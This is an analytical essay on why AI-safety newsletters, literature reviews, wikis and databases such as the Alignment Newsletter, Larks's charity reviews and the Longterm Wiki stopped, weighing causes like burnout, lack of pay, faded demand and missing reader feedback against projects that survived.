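The 2025 Shallow Review contained false entries even though its team limited its models to simple tasks, went through the links by hand and asked fifty researchers to look at the parts they knew. After it came out, someone at AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, wrote that the review listed three pieces of the company's work under titles that didn't exist, though the links led to real work with other names. A critique listed beside them did not exist, and its web address was obviously a placeholder that a language model had made up. The commenter didn't know how many other entries had the same problem. The team told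 another reader that it had written the review entirely itself and had described the specific ways it used models. Those included extracting details from web pages and formatting the text, and either step may have introduced the false titles.

The Longterm Wiki relied on software far more heavily. Gooen estimated that having the model write a basic page cost $3 to $6, and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. In February 2026 the wiki's front page, *AI Safety Knowledge Base*, listed 641 pages, covering 62 risks, 123 approaches and policies, and 99 organisations, among other things. At Gooen's prices, the whole wiki would have cost between about $1,900 and $19,000 to draft. Arbital had spent years and much of its investors' money and produced far fewer explanations of AI risk.

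According to Longterm Wiki's *About This Wiki*, an automated process graded each page on focus, novelty, rigour, completeness, concreteness and usefulness for decisions, and combined the grades into a score out of 100. The rules forbade anyone to set a score by hand. This stopped editors from inflating the scores of their own pages, but it also means that a score doesn't show whether a knowledgeable person has read the page and found it right. More than twenty automatic checks also ran on the text. *About This Wiki* describes seven of them, which look for faults such as broken links between pages, badly formed diagrams and misplaced dollar signs, and none of the seven compares a claim with its source.

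The documentation also refers to a plan for two person-years of work. At Sempere's rate of $57 an hour, that would cost about $236,000, at least twelve times as much as drafting the pages. So even the people building a wiki with a language model expected most of the expense to be human time. The wiki has a page on the lessons of Arbital, AISafety.info and similar projects, so they knew the history too.

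Nobody has maintained the wiki since May 2026, according to its own notice. Gooen announced his move to Google DeepMind the next month, which may have contributed, but the only evidence is that the dates are close. His tight computing budget may also have mattered, since a wiki written by a model costs money every time the model revises a page. Either way, the volume of new papers was not the problem, because the model could have kept writing pages as quickly as before if someone had kept running it and paying for it. Two of the pages revised in February analyse Anthropic's finances using that month's valuation of $380 billion, so they started to go out of date as soon as the company's value changed.

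Grokipedia, a general encyclopedia, is a much larger example. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, with about 885,000 articles written by its language model, Grok. It later passed six million articles. Readers could suggest corrections through a form, and the software approved or rejected them, typically within about three minutes in the early months. Grok also proposed its own edits, which by early 2026 outnumbered those from people.

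Grokipedia stopped updating its articles on or about April 24, 2026, and xAI did not announce it. DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported the halt in August in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They had noticed suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks and wondered whether the software was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted a plain fact, that the rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. That suggestion stayed in the queue too. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found 13,002 suggestions waiting and no decisions from the previous three months. Factual corrections made up 97% of all submissions, and the software had been accepting about three-quarters of those, so junk submissions did not explain the halt. They also compared archived copies of some 480 pages from before and after April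 24 and found no changes to the article text.

DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether xAI had abandoned the encyclopedia or was preparing a large revision. Grok's own edits declined in stages between March and mid-April, before the queue froze. That looks more like a decision inside the company than a sudden fault, though xAI has not explained it. The usual shortages don't apply here, because the writing was automatic and xAI could pay for far more computing than any alignment wiki could.

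Grokipedia also had committed volunteers. Thirteen people had sent in 42.6% of all human suggestions, and one of them had submitted more than 8,000 corrections. When the software stopped deciding on suggestions, they could not continue, because only xAI could change an article. Volunteers on an ordinary wiki can keep editing after its founder loses interest, but xAI had handed all the decisions to its own software, so the encyclopedia depended completely on the company's continued attention. The freeze also left readers worse off than an openly closed site would have, because millions of pages still looked current. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of other AI systems, so old text can spread well beyond the site.

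Automated work has lasted better where the task is counting. ETO's research almanac covered 2017 to 2022 when the observatory wrote its overview of safety research, and its tables now cover 2019 to 2024. An institution maintains it and can add new data to the same tables without explaining new ideas. The almanac shows how many articles came from China and how often others cited them, but a newcomer has to look elsewhere to learn which ones matter.

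The conference project goes further by using a model to sort safety papers into 17 subfields and give a reason for each classification. Its makers published these reasons so that others could check them, but they reported no error rate for the sorting. They found that models were poor at judging how much a paper bears on the most extreme risks from AI, which is close to the judgement readers wanted from Shah. A small grant from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, funded the work. The makers released their data and scripts, so somebody else could add the NeurIPS papers missing from the 2026 count. They suggest extending the project to preprints and forum posts, but have not said whether or how often they will update it.

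## Fifth explanation: the project was no longer needed, or nobody could tell

According to the fifth explanation, some projects stopped for good reason. The need they were started to meet faded, and carrying on would have wasted time that could go to research. In other cases the need remained, but readers wrote in so rarely that the maintainer couldn't tell, and turned to work with more visible results. The first four explanations instead treat a lapse as a loss that more people, credit, money or hours would have prevented.

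If this explanation is right, we would expect the need to have faded at about the time the project stopped, and readers not to have looked for a replacement. We would also expect maintainers who quit for lack of feedback to have said so. Larks's annual review fits this explanation best, because he said that the people he wrote for had less use for it.

### Larks's guide for small donors

Larks wrote six editions, from 2016 to 2021, for people deciding which AI safety organisations to give money to. He compared his role to that of GiveWell, which assesses global health charities, and of a securities analyst. Each year he read a large part of what the organisations had published, judged it, and compared his judgement with their budgets. He also looked at their savings to see how urgently they needed money. For the last edition he sent drafts to more than twenty organisations for comment.

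By then he doubted how much a guide like this could do. The field had more money and more researchers, and he wrote that both made things harder for individual donors. More of the best work was happening inside companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where donors could do little, and many of the non-profits were well funded. He gave similar reasons for his own choice, which he put in a simple cipher so that readers would make up their minds before seeing it, and added that other organisations disclosed too little for him to evaluate them. He gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers would choose where his money went.

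Larks still meant to write another edition when he published the 2021 review. In it he advertised for a research assistant, because he was spending more of his time collecting scattered information and less on analysis. Eight months later, on August 30, Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* that he would stop, and said he was telling people in case somebody wanted to take over.

He gave four reasons. The review took a lot of time, and he was busy. He had also acquired many conflicts of interest, after years of holding himself and others to strict standards about such conflicts. He could not disclose some of them, and in the last edition he had told readers to assume he might have a conflict over any organisation in it. He had written the review partly to stay involved in the community, and he was no longer at risk of drifting away.

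The remaining reason was that large donors had made small donors' choices matter less. If someone gives $1,000 to a large organisation that Open Philanthropy already supports, Open Philanthropy can give it $1,000 less, leaving its budget unchanged. It therefore hardly matters which of these organisations a small donor picks. If the large donors have turned a large organisation down, a small donor who disagrees with them is probably wrong. A small organisation unknown to the large donors might deserve support, but Larks thought he probably couldn't help anyone find it.

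This is a good argument, but it leaves out organisations that large donors know and support only in part, or avoid for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Nuño Sempere and Ozzie Gooen both replied to it on the forum within days. Sempere thought the review could now do good by changing the minds of the large donors themselves, and suggested hiring a research assistant, as Larks had already tried to do. Gooen thought the total benefit "might be higher than ever", because more people were making more decisions, although Larks's time had also become more valuable.

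The argument also depended on the large donors staying. Larks named two, Open Philanthropy and FTX, and FTX collapsed ten weeks later. In 2023 the first edition of the Shallow Review, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, reported that a shortage of money was holding up some good work. It advised donors to use funds, whose specialists would choose for them at no charge, and did not conclude that they needed a new comparison of charities. Larks had done more or less the same with his own money, and the advice suggests he was right that a small donor no longer needed 22 organisations weighed one by one.

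Larks did not resume the reviews after the loss of one of the large donors, so those donors may not have been his main reason for stopping. In a later forum thread he gave a different account. The reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and it was never clear to him how many people they helped. They received plenty of upvotes, but so did posts that had taken much less effort, and he had few other ways to judge. Asked whether donors had acted on the reviews, he said that some had told him so, sometimes years afterwards and usually without figures. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but Larks learned of it long afterwards and knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

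This fits the second explanation as well as the fifth, since painful work is easier to bear when you can see that it helps someone. A researcher may put up with a dull month because it ends in a paper, but Larks got upvotes, from which he could learn very little about whether his work had helped anyone.

### The bounty and the volunteer

In the same thread, a staff member at Manifund, the charitable funding website, offered to pay Larks a bounty for the editions he had already written, to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023, or both. Larks published no edition for either year, and neither of them has said publicly whether they discussed the offer. Such offers were rare. A commenter under *Retroactive funding for alignment* had spent about two years trying to build a system for funders to reward work after it had proved useful, but could find no such funders after FTX collapsed.

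The bounty came too late to test whether money would have kept the review going. Larks had been out of the habit for at least a year when it was offered, and money would not have removed his conflicts of interest or his uncertainty about who was reading.

Much earlier, a reader had commented on the LessWrong copy of Larks's announcement that he had informally committed to taking over, and asked when the next edition was due. Larks answered that he usually aimed for mid-December, in time for the American season of charitable giving. That left the volunteer about three and a half months to do a job that Larks had learned over six years and was himself finding too much. Unlike Shah, Larks did everything a departing maintainer could reasonably do to open the job to someone else, short of finding a host, but no successor edition seems to have appeared.

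### Readers who were not donors

Larks judged the review by what it did for donors, but many of its readers were not donating. This was already visible in the comments on *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. One person who thanked him had been struggling with the problem the review addressed, and another pointed out that it would also suit people who only wanted an overview of the research papers from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

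When Larks stopped, a LessWrong reader wrote that he would miss the reviews, although he had never cared about where to donate. He used them to catch up on research he had missed, and he told beginners to pick a dozen papers that sounded interesting from each edition. LessWrong's staff promoted the 2021 edition and repeated their earlier view that almost anyone working on alignment could use it. Shah told his subscribers that he looked forward to it every year because it showed him how much his newsletter left out. In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, one reader wrote that Larks's conclusions about the direction of the field were much harder to produce than the summaries.

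Overviews were still needed in 2022. Thomas and Eli published one that year and listed Larks's reviews among its predecessors. Somebody then asked for an update under Larks's last edition, explaining that newer overviews like Thomas and Eli's were good but did not set out the options for donors. The Shallow Review, which began the following year, mentioned "the late Larks reviews" when explaining that directing donations was not its main aim.

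The fifth explanation is partly right about Larks. The need for his charity comparison had shrunk, and he was entitled to stop. But the need for his research summaries, which he had met almost by accident, was growing, and no other annual review met it until late 2023. He could have dropped the budgets and kept the summaries. He doesn't seem to have considered this, perhaps because comparing charities was what interested him, or because reading the papers was most of the work.

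### The database that asked whether anyone was using it

When Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database in December 2020, they tried to avoid this problem by asking readers to tell them whether it was useful. They gave examples of what to write, such as that the database had informed a donation or turned up an unfamiliar paper, and said that comments like these would help them decide whether to put in more effort. They also hoped that maintaining the database would appeal to a graduate student, who would gain a broad view of the field.

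They got some of what they asked for. One reader thanked them for lists of papers that he would probably have missed, and another found the charts exceptionally informative. A researcher named Jacob complained in detail that the database favoured organisations over individuals, and that this would hurt junior doctoral students most. One of the makers replied that the database was "a personal side project, not my day job", and that neither he nor Deibel had the technical knowledge to judge which papers mattered. He said they needed experts to sort batches of papers and encouraged Jacob to send his students, but nobody seems to have taken on the work.

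More substantial signs of use came later, mostly from people building something else. In August 2021 Gooen released AI Safety Papers, a website for searching the database, with Shah's summaries attached to the papers. Riedel and Deibel then expected to update the data every several months, depending on interest. But the newest items were still from December 2020. A visitor later asked for more recent papers and offered to help find them, but got no visible answer.

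The following month Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) used the database to test language models in *RAFT*, a benchmark of 11 sorting tasks of the kind people give to research assistants. In one task the model had to decide whether a paper was about the safety of transformative AI. It saw 50 labelled examples and then sorted 1,639 more papers. On this task GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, scored 0.66 out of 1, and people hired online scored 0.61. Over all 11 tasks the people scored 0.74 and GPT-3 scored 0.63. The safety task was hard for anyone without training in the field, which supports what the database's makers had told Jacob.

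Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made larger use of the database in *Understanding AI alignment research*, published in June 2022. They started from it to build a single collection of the field's writing that software could read. They added papers from Larks's last review and Shah's newsletter, 420 of Shah's summaries, 49 articles from Distill, 223 pages from Arbital and 132 from the wiki that became AISafety.info. They drew on six of the nine projects in this history, four of which had already stopped or would never publish again. They also complained that earlier catalogues were out of date.

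The database's age made it a misleading record of the field's growth. Kirchner and colleagues found that the number of alignment papers on arXiv seemed to fall sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept rising. They suspected that the collection was missing recent papers, and trained a program to recognise alignment research from a paper's title and abstract. Given one alignment paper and one other paper that alignment researchers had cited, it ranked the alignment paper higher about three times in four. When they ran it over arXiv's AI section and added the papers it picked out, the count instead rose about as fast as the number of forum posts. The program must have let in some papers that don't belong, but the result suggests that the 2020 drop that had puzzled Riedel and Deibel was largely due to papers they had not yet found.

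Demand has continued since the project ended. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a new database that one person built, using Anthropic's model to read the papers. The database's forum posts and blogs come from a collection that AISafety.info's volunteers maintain under the same name as the 2022 collection.

The fifth explanation therefore fits the database poorly. Riedel co-authored the benchmark, and he and Deibel had helped Gooen with the website, so by the end of 2021 they had better evidence of use than Larks ever received. They lacked someone to do the work who could tell a notable paper from an ordinary one.

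### What Shah knew about his readers

The Alignment Newsletter has the most complete readership figures, but they left its writer, Shah, almost as uncertain as Larks was. The table compares the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* with the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*. The numbers of people who clicked are calculated from Shah's percentages.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
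|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share opening a typical issue | Just over 50% | 39% |
| People opening it | About 450 | About 950 |
| Share clicking a link | 10–15% | 4% |
| People clicking a link | About 90 to 130 | About 100 |

Over two years the audience nearly tripled and the number of people opening each issue doubled, but the number clicking through to a paper barely changed. Shah wasn't worried. He thought his summaries had become full enough to replace the papers, he was covering fewer papers, and he expected some subscribers to lose interest and ignore the emails. These explanations are plausible, but they also mean that clicks, the only figure that had shown readers doing something, were no longer informative. Satisfied and bored readers would both skip the links.

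He didn't know who most of the readers were. In 2019 he estimated that at most 100 to 200 researchers in the field could have subscribed, which left about 700 subscribers unexplained. So he picked 25 at random and looked them up. Six were researchers who had shown no public interest in AI safety, and he couldn't easily find another five. The rest were a mixture of students, people from startups, and people who worked on or worried about extreme risks. He had met eight of the 25. He found it very hard to work out why the people he didn't know had signed up.

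Apart from one colleague at CHAI, readers commented on the content of Shah's newsletter only about once every three or four weeks. With 450 people opening each issue, that is roughly one comment per 1,500 opens. Shah knew of hardly any mistakes he had made, and he thought this was because he got so little feedback, not because he had made few. He thought the benefits to his reputation alone would not have justified the time. Enough researchers had thanked him that he believed the newsletter was worth writing, but he saw a real chance that he would change his mind if he understood what readers got from it. In April 2021 he was still just as uncertain.

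But he continued for more than three years after he first described the problem, so uncertainty alone did not stop him. It may have made stopping easier once he was tired and busy.

### Why silence proves little

Each reader of a newsletter or reference work gains a little, and hardly any gain enough to write to thank the people who produce it. Suppose each of the 450 people who opened an issue in 2019 saved ten minutes of searching for papers. Together they saved 75 hours, about four times what the issue took to produce. A research collaborator who saved that much time would say thank you, but none of these readers had a reason to write.

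Some of Shah's readers explained their silence when he asked. One said that most people read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment, and that those who did see it might not care about the same paper. Shah's habit of avoiding harsh judgements also gave people little to correct. The same reader valued the newsletter, and wrote that he didn't know how he would find all the new papers without it.

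One month without feedback is weak evidence that a project is useless. Suppose a maintainer thinks a project is equally likely to be useful or useless. With invented numbers, suppose also that a useful project gets no feedback in 70% of months and a useless one in 90%. One silent month then moves the odds from 1:1 to 7:9, so the chance that the project is useful falls from 50% to 44%. If months were independent, twelve silent ones in a row would lower it to about 5%. But months aren't independent, because the same shy readers stay quiet all year, so the true figure would be much higher. Maintainers who treat each silent month as independent evidence will therefore give up too early.

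Praise is also weak evidence, because an upvote takes almost no effort. Arbital's team heard a lot of enthusiasm but had never tested whether there was demand.

### How makers could find out

Shah could have used the 25 names he drew to get a better measure than an open survey, which mostly reaches people who like a project enough to answer. If he had written to the 25 and asked each for the last paper they had read because of the newsletter, he would have learned more from even ten replies than from a year of comments, including from people who couldn't think of one.

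Larks could also have measured his review's effect. He put his own donation decision in cipher so that donors would decide for themselves before reading it. If they had also noted where they meant to give before opening the review, and reported any change, he could have estimated how much money he had moved. He did ask donors to tell him, and the organisations they gave to, when the review had helped, but the request came at the end of a very long post and was easy to miss.

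The most convincing test would be randomised. Shah could have summarised a random half of the hundred or so articles in his 2019 backlog, then compared the two halves' downloads and citations a year later. Any difference would have come from the newsletter or from luck. The test would take little extra work, since the writer has to leave some papers out anyway, but with 50 papers on each side it would detect only a large effect. It would also measure only attention, so a newsletter that steered readers towards the wrong papers could still score well.

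Asking for money in advance is a cruder way to measure demand, but it needs no statistics. When small donors on Manifund funded the 2024 Shallow Review, its makers knew before they started that some people wanted it enough to pay for it. Students and newcomers may gain the most from a good review but have the least money to pledge, so a failed appeal would be weaker evidence about demand than a successful one.

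## Testing the explanations against the cases

Most of the stopped projects seem to fit whichever explanation we have in mind when we look at them one at a time, so it helps to compare them. The table covers the six projects that have stopped and the Longterm Wiki, which nobody has maintained since May 2026. We mark a condition "present" if the maker's account or the dates show it near the end of the project, whether or not it caused the stop. We mark it "absent" if the evidence suggests otherwise, and "unknown" if there is too little evidence to judge.

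| Project | Main writer turned to other work | Work tiring, or few willing to do it | No pay for upkeep | Field outgrew the project | Need faded, or makers couldn't tell | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Shah's July 2022 issue and his two retrospectives |
| Larks's annual review | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | His last edition, his 2022 announcement and a later forum thread |
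| Distill | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Present | The editors' posts of 2018 and 2021 |
| Arbital | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Andreev's 2018 account |
| TAI Safety Bibliographic Database | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent | Later uses by other people |
| Rethink Priorities' forum summaries | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unknown | The writer's announcement of a break |
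| Longterm Wiki | Present | Unknown | Present | Absent | Unknown | The wiki's notice and Gooen's June 2026 post |

Larks's review has every condition, so it is the least useful case for choosing between the explanations, even though Larks wrote more frankly about stopping than most makers. Four of the database's five cells are unknown because Riedel and Deibel never explained why they stopped.

In four projects the main writer turned to other work, and in four the makers wore out or could not find enough people willing to help. At least one of these conditions holds for every project except the database. This is only weak evidence for the explanations, because people who give up any optional task, such as running a choir, have usually become busy or tired.

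The growth of the field explains the cases least well. Only Larks complained near the end that gathering material was crowding out the analysis. Shah had the same worry in 2019, but he went on to write longer summaries of fewer papers.

Some cells would change if the table counted only the reasons that makers gave for stopping. It marks lack of pay as present for Larks and Distill because Larks and Distill's editors worked unpaid, but neither gave lack of money as a reason. Only the Longterm Wiki would remain in the pay column, and even there Gooen mentioned a tight computing budget at QURI, not at the wiki in particular. The second column combines tiredness with lack of credit. Shah was tired, but he didn't lack credit, since in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* he called the newsletter "the thing for which I'm best known".

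### Four projects that kept going

A condition explains little if projects that survived had it too. Four in the same field make a useful comparison.

*AXRP*, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, publishes interviews with researchers about their papers, along with transcripts. Daniel Filan launched it in December 2020 and is its only host. It accepts donations from listeners, and its website lists no parent organisation. It had 63 episodes by September 2026, the latest released on August 2, about half a year after the one before.

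The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has published the *AI Safety Newsletter* since 2023. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, signs the issues with Laura Hiscott, presumably as part of their jobs. Issue 86 came out on November 24, 2026, the ninth in a row to appear exactly two weeks after the one before. Hendrycks was earlier one of the two volunteers who helped Shah in the Alignment Newsletter's first year.

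Since about 2024, Johannes Gasteiger has picked and summarised the best safety papers in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a free monthly digest that he writes alone, with no apparent host. By late 2025 he was also working on alignment at Anthropic. By June 2026 his LessWrong page had two editions later than January's, at least one fewer than a monthly schedule would have produced. It is unclear whether he is still publishing in December.

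The LessWrong annual review asks the site's users each winter to nominate, criticise and vote on posts that are at least a year old. The site's team has opened seven rounds since November 2019, and at least three different people have launched them. The site asks readers for donations, as LessWrong (2025) did in December of that year. The latest results came out on February 7, 2026. The next round is due about now, since every earlier one opened between November 21 and December 5.

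Two of these four projects depend on one person, as did four of the seven that stopped, so this hardly distinguishes the two groups. Gasteiger works at an AI company. The LessWrong team also has doubts about whether the work is worthwhile. In *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), which opened the latest round, team member RobertM, who counted himself among the sceptics, wrote that the team argues every year about whether the review is a good use of time. He said they always either decide that it is or get so tired of arguing that "sheer momentum" carries them on.

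The review also faced the growth that supposedly overwhelms curators. The first round covered 1,500 posts and the latest 4,826, an increase of about 21% a year, which is close to the usual estimates for the whole field of technical safety. The team added a quick preliminary vote so that most posts would drop out before anyone had to write about them. In the latest round, voters nominated 671 posts, and 196 of those received at least one review and a positive vote total. The team has also dropped some of the expensive parts, printing books of the best posts only for the first three rounds and giving prizes only for the first four.

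None of the four does quite what the stopped projects did, so the comparison is uneven. The Center's newsletter reports news, including elections and company announcements, to readers with no technical background. AXRP lets researchers explain their own work, and LessWrong ranks posts that its users have already written. Gasteiger's digest is the closest to Shah's newsletter, since a researcher reads new papers and says which ones matter, but it also looks the least secure of the four.

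### Would pay have prevented the stop?

The Longterm Wiki is the best candidate for a project that more money would have saved, because running its model costs money every time it revises a page. AISafety.info is a weaker candidate because it has kept going, though it seems to have added new answers more slowly after its paid fellowships ended.

Three cases count against lack of pay as the explanation. Arbital paid its staff, and Rethink Priorities paid the writer of its summaries. Stafforini received three grants in a row for the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki and still left for other work. The Alignment Newsletter is a better test, because pay was introduced partway through. CHAI announced the offer of pay in September 2019, but most of Shah's contributors had stopped writing by April 2021, and there is no sign that Shah had withdrawn the offer. CHAI didn't give the rate, though, so the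 money may have been too little to affect anyone's plans.

Pay seems to go with regular publication more than with survival. Among the survivors, the Center for AI Safety and LessWrong, which have staff, publish on time, while Filan and Gasteiger, who don't appear to draw a salary for this work, have kept going with gaps. Rethink Priorities' summaries came out weekly while someone had the job. A salary may keep a publication on schedule, which helps readers a good deal, but only for as long as the employer wants the project.

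Manifund's offer to Larks was the closest thing to an experiment. Larks had stopped, somebody offered to pay for new editions, and none appeared. If Larks or Manifund disclosed what sum they discussed and why nothing came of it, we would learn more from that than from any of the other cases. Funders could also publish the upkeep applications they refused, with names removed, since we now see only the grants they made. Asking departing maintainers how much money would have kept them for another year would cover those who never applied, although people are not very good at answering such questions.

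### Would more people have prevented it?

Having more people seems to help some projects continue, but it isn't always enough. Recruits put the Alignment Newsletter back on a weekly schedule in 2019, and the Shallow Review has a team and is still going. But Distill's editors, as a group, tired of the work, and Arbital stopped even though it had about a dozen regular writers at its height. Larks found a volunteer who informally committed to take over, but no edition followed.

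These cases conflict less if we ask which part of the work the extra people took on. According to Filan, AXRP changed its sound editor in March 2022 and again in October 2024. The show continued because one competent sound editor can take over from another. Nobody has replaced Filan as host, and it's hard to say what would happen if he left.

Alignment researchers disagreed about which sort of job Shah's had been. In 2023 a commenter on LessWrong complained that alignment newsletters "don't live" and suggested that the site pay someone part-time to write one, which he didn't think required Shah's competence. Somebody replied that the skills were very rare, because summarising well is hard and having interesting opinions about the papers is harder. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter is some evidence for the first commenter's view. Early issues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum credit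 aogara alongside Hendrycks, and Hiscott is now credited in aogara's place, so the newsletter has survived a change of writer. But it is mostly journalism, and organisations know how to hire journalists. Gasteiger's selection is, by its own description, "Obviously, subjective", and a successor would have to offer different opinions.

LessWrong shares even the work of judgement among its users. In the latest round 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted, and most of them had to do only a little. This works because the users have already read many of the posts, and it would be much harder with papers that nobody has read. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki describes a review modelled on LessWrong's in the past tense. That review may have finished rather than failed, since its aim was to find the best writing of the forum's first decade.

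To tell whether a shortage of skilled people prevented a handover, we would need to know whom the departing maintainer asked, what the offer was, and why the person declined or gave up. Usually only the maintainer's account survives. Larks's volunteer never explained what happened. Rethink Priorities said it would hire someone for the summaries, but not whether it advertised the job or how many people applied. A shortage would explain the outcome if Rethink Priorities looked and found no suitable candidate, but not if it never looked.

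### Did a job at an AI company end the work?

Gooen's work at QURI stopped when he left for Google DeepMind. Shah sent 51 issues after joining the same company, and Gasteiger was still publishing his monthly picks while working at Anthropic. No maker of the other stopped projects gave a company job as the reason. So the explanation that AI companies hire away the field's curators fits one case well and another loosely.

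Taking a company job ends a full-time project such as Gooen's at once, but it only leaves less time for a side project, and the effect may take a year or more to show. Shah's newsletter was still weekly six months after he started his job, came out less often later in 2021 and paused after January 2022. Gasteiger fell behind in 2026, but his profile doesn't give the date he joined Anthropic, so we can't tell how long after joining that was.

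Conflicts of interest seem to have mattered less than critics feared. The papers of the month in Gasteiger's January 2026 edition were about detectors that use little compute to catch jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). He notes in his summary that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use them. On social media, he labels his opinions as his own. Readers can discount his choices when they involve his employer, as Shah told his own readers to do. Larks is the only maker who named conflicts of interest among his reasons for stopping, and he never said that he worked for an AI company.

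Hiring may do more damage by keeping projects from starting than by ending existing ones. A graduate student who would have started a newsletter in 2024 might have taken a research job instead, and no list of stopped projects would include that newsletter. For people who did start, a log of weekly hours for the year before and the year after a change of job would be enough to test the effect of hiring. Shah kept careful estimates of his time for 2018 and 2019 but published nothing comparable after he moved, when it would have been most useful.

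### Was the product still wanted?

The best evidence about demand for the Alignment Newsletter comes from a survey that ran in June and July 2022, just as the newsletter was stopping. Filan designed the survey to find out how useful his podcast was, and kept his name off it so that people would rate the podcast honestly. Shah advertised it on July 5, in his second-to-last issue. Ninety-nine people picked the resources they had used for more than half an hour from a list of 24 books, courses, podcasts and other resources, and rated each from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful).

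Filan multiplied each resource's average rating by the number of people who rated it, to measure how much use people got from it in total. The 80,000 Hours podcast led with 167 points, the newsletter came fifth with 117, and AXRP had 59. Among people trying to move into alignment, the newsletter was second. Paid technical alignment researchers rated it 3.2 on average, below only AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers.

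We can also estimate from the published totals how many people these figures are based on. The newsletter's average among all participants was at most 2.5, so at least 45 of the 99 must have used it. Its total among the paid researchers was at most 19, so no more than six of them can have rated it, and their average of 3.2 is weak evidence. The sample also leans towards the newsletter's readers, because Shah had sent them the survey. Even so, people were still using the newsletter and found it useful, although no issue had come out for five months.

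Larks's review was on the same list and didn't reach any of the top rankings that Filan published. That fits Larks's own feeling that the need had shrunk. So does the fact that LessWrong's editors left his reviews out of their printed books because they were very long and of little interest three years later. Distill's editors had also stopped believing in their journal. The evidence suggests that the database was still needed, since other people went on building things with it.

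New digests have kept appearing since Shah stopped. The Guardrail, a weekly digest, chose ten papers from 681 in one week of February 2026, then ten each from 732 and 1,075 in the next two weeks. Checking 1,075 papers at three minutes each would take 54 hours, so software presumably does most of the sorting. New digests are weaker evidence of demand than they seem, because people also start them to learn the field, as Shah did.

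The *Alignment Newsletter* still had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to its page, but this doesn't settle the question, because people rarely leave a mailing list that has stopped sending them anything. It would be more useful to know how many opened issue 172 when it arrived after a five-month gap, and how many of those had signed up to another digest by then. Shah's mailing software probably recorded the opens.

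### Why so few cases settle so little

Eleven projects is a small number for testing five explanations. Suppose a condition held in five of the seven stopped projects and in only one of the four survivors. If the condition had nothing to do with stopping and we assigned it at random to six of the eleven projects, at least five of those six would be stopped projects in 91 of the 462 possible arrangements, or about one time in five. If we check several conditions, we should expect to find a pattern like that by luck.

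The conditions can also cause one another. Shah may have tired of reading papers because he was learning less from them. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether he stopped because he was tired or because he had better things to do, since both would be part of the same chain of causes. A table with a separate column for each explanation cannot show that chain.

The makers also gave their accounts at different times. Andreev wrote his while he was closing the company. Larks gave one set of reasons in his announcement and stressed different ones later. The writer of the forum summaries was announcing a break of a few months and had no reason to explain a permanent end.

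The worst weakness is probably that the survivors were chosen after the fact. Suppose fifteen digests start in the same year and each has a 30% chance of stopping each year, whatever its pay, staff or host. After three years about five will be left. Their makers would give sensible accounts of good habits that had made no difference. Two of the survivors here, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter and Gasteiger's digest, are also younger than four years and three months, the age Shah's newsletter had reached when he sent its last issue.

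Even whether a project counts as stopped or surviving depends on when we look. AXRP's gap in the first half of 2026 was about as long as the Alignment Newsletter's in the first half of 2022, and both then resumed. Filan published one AXRP episode in August 2026. Shah published two issues of the newsletter in July 2022 and none since. A comparison that ended in the summer of 2022 would have counted the newsletter as surviving.

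A fairer test would use a list of projects made before anyone knew which of them would last, such as Filan's survey. Seven of its 24 resources were series that their makers could continue: Shah's newsletter, Larks's review, AXRP, Rob Miles's videos, the ML Safety Newsletter, and the podcasts of 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Shah and Larks had stopped by the end of that August, and AXRP was still going four years later. Someone could check the other four in an afternoon, and ask all seven makers how many hours they spent, how many readers they had, and whom, if anyone, they had asked to take over.

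## What studies of abandoned projects in other fields show

Researchers in other fields have followed hundreds or thousands of projects instead of eleven, and some worked from a list made before anyone knew which projects would last. None of them studied newsletters or wikis, though. The two large studies of software excluded curated lists of books and links because they contain no software, although those lists were the entries closest to an alignment curator's work.

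### Why software developers stop

Open-source software is software that anyone may read, change and reuse the code of. Volunteers write much of it, often on GitHub, a website that stores code and records every change. For *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, Coelho and Valente (2017) started with GitHub's 5,000 most-starred projects. They selected those that had gone a year without changes or that their developers had declared dead, and asked 414 developers why they had stopped. They received 118 replies and found 36 more explanations in the projects' documentation. After excluding projects that developers planned to resume or considered finished, they had 104 failed projects.

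The table matches the developers' reasons to the explanations for alignment projects. The counts add up to 110 because six projects had more than one reason.

| Reason | Projects | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger competitor appeared | 27 | Need faded |
| The program was obsolete | 20 | Need faded |
| Lack of time | 18 | Maker turned to other work |
| Lack of interest | 18 | Maker turned to other work, or tired of it |
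| Outdated technology | 14 | None |
| Code hard to maintain | 7 | Work too hard |
| Conflicts among developers | 3 | None |
| Legal problems or a company takeover | 3 | None |

The fifth explanation fits these projects better than it fit the alignment projects. However, much of the competition came from Google and Apple, which released their own versions of tools that volunteers had built for the companies' phones. Once the official tool does the same job, almost nobody needs the volunteer's. A new alignment newsletter doesn't replace an old one as completely, because readers may want both editors' opinions.

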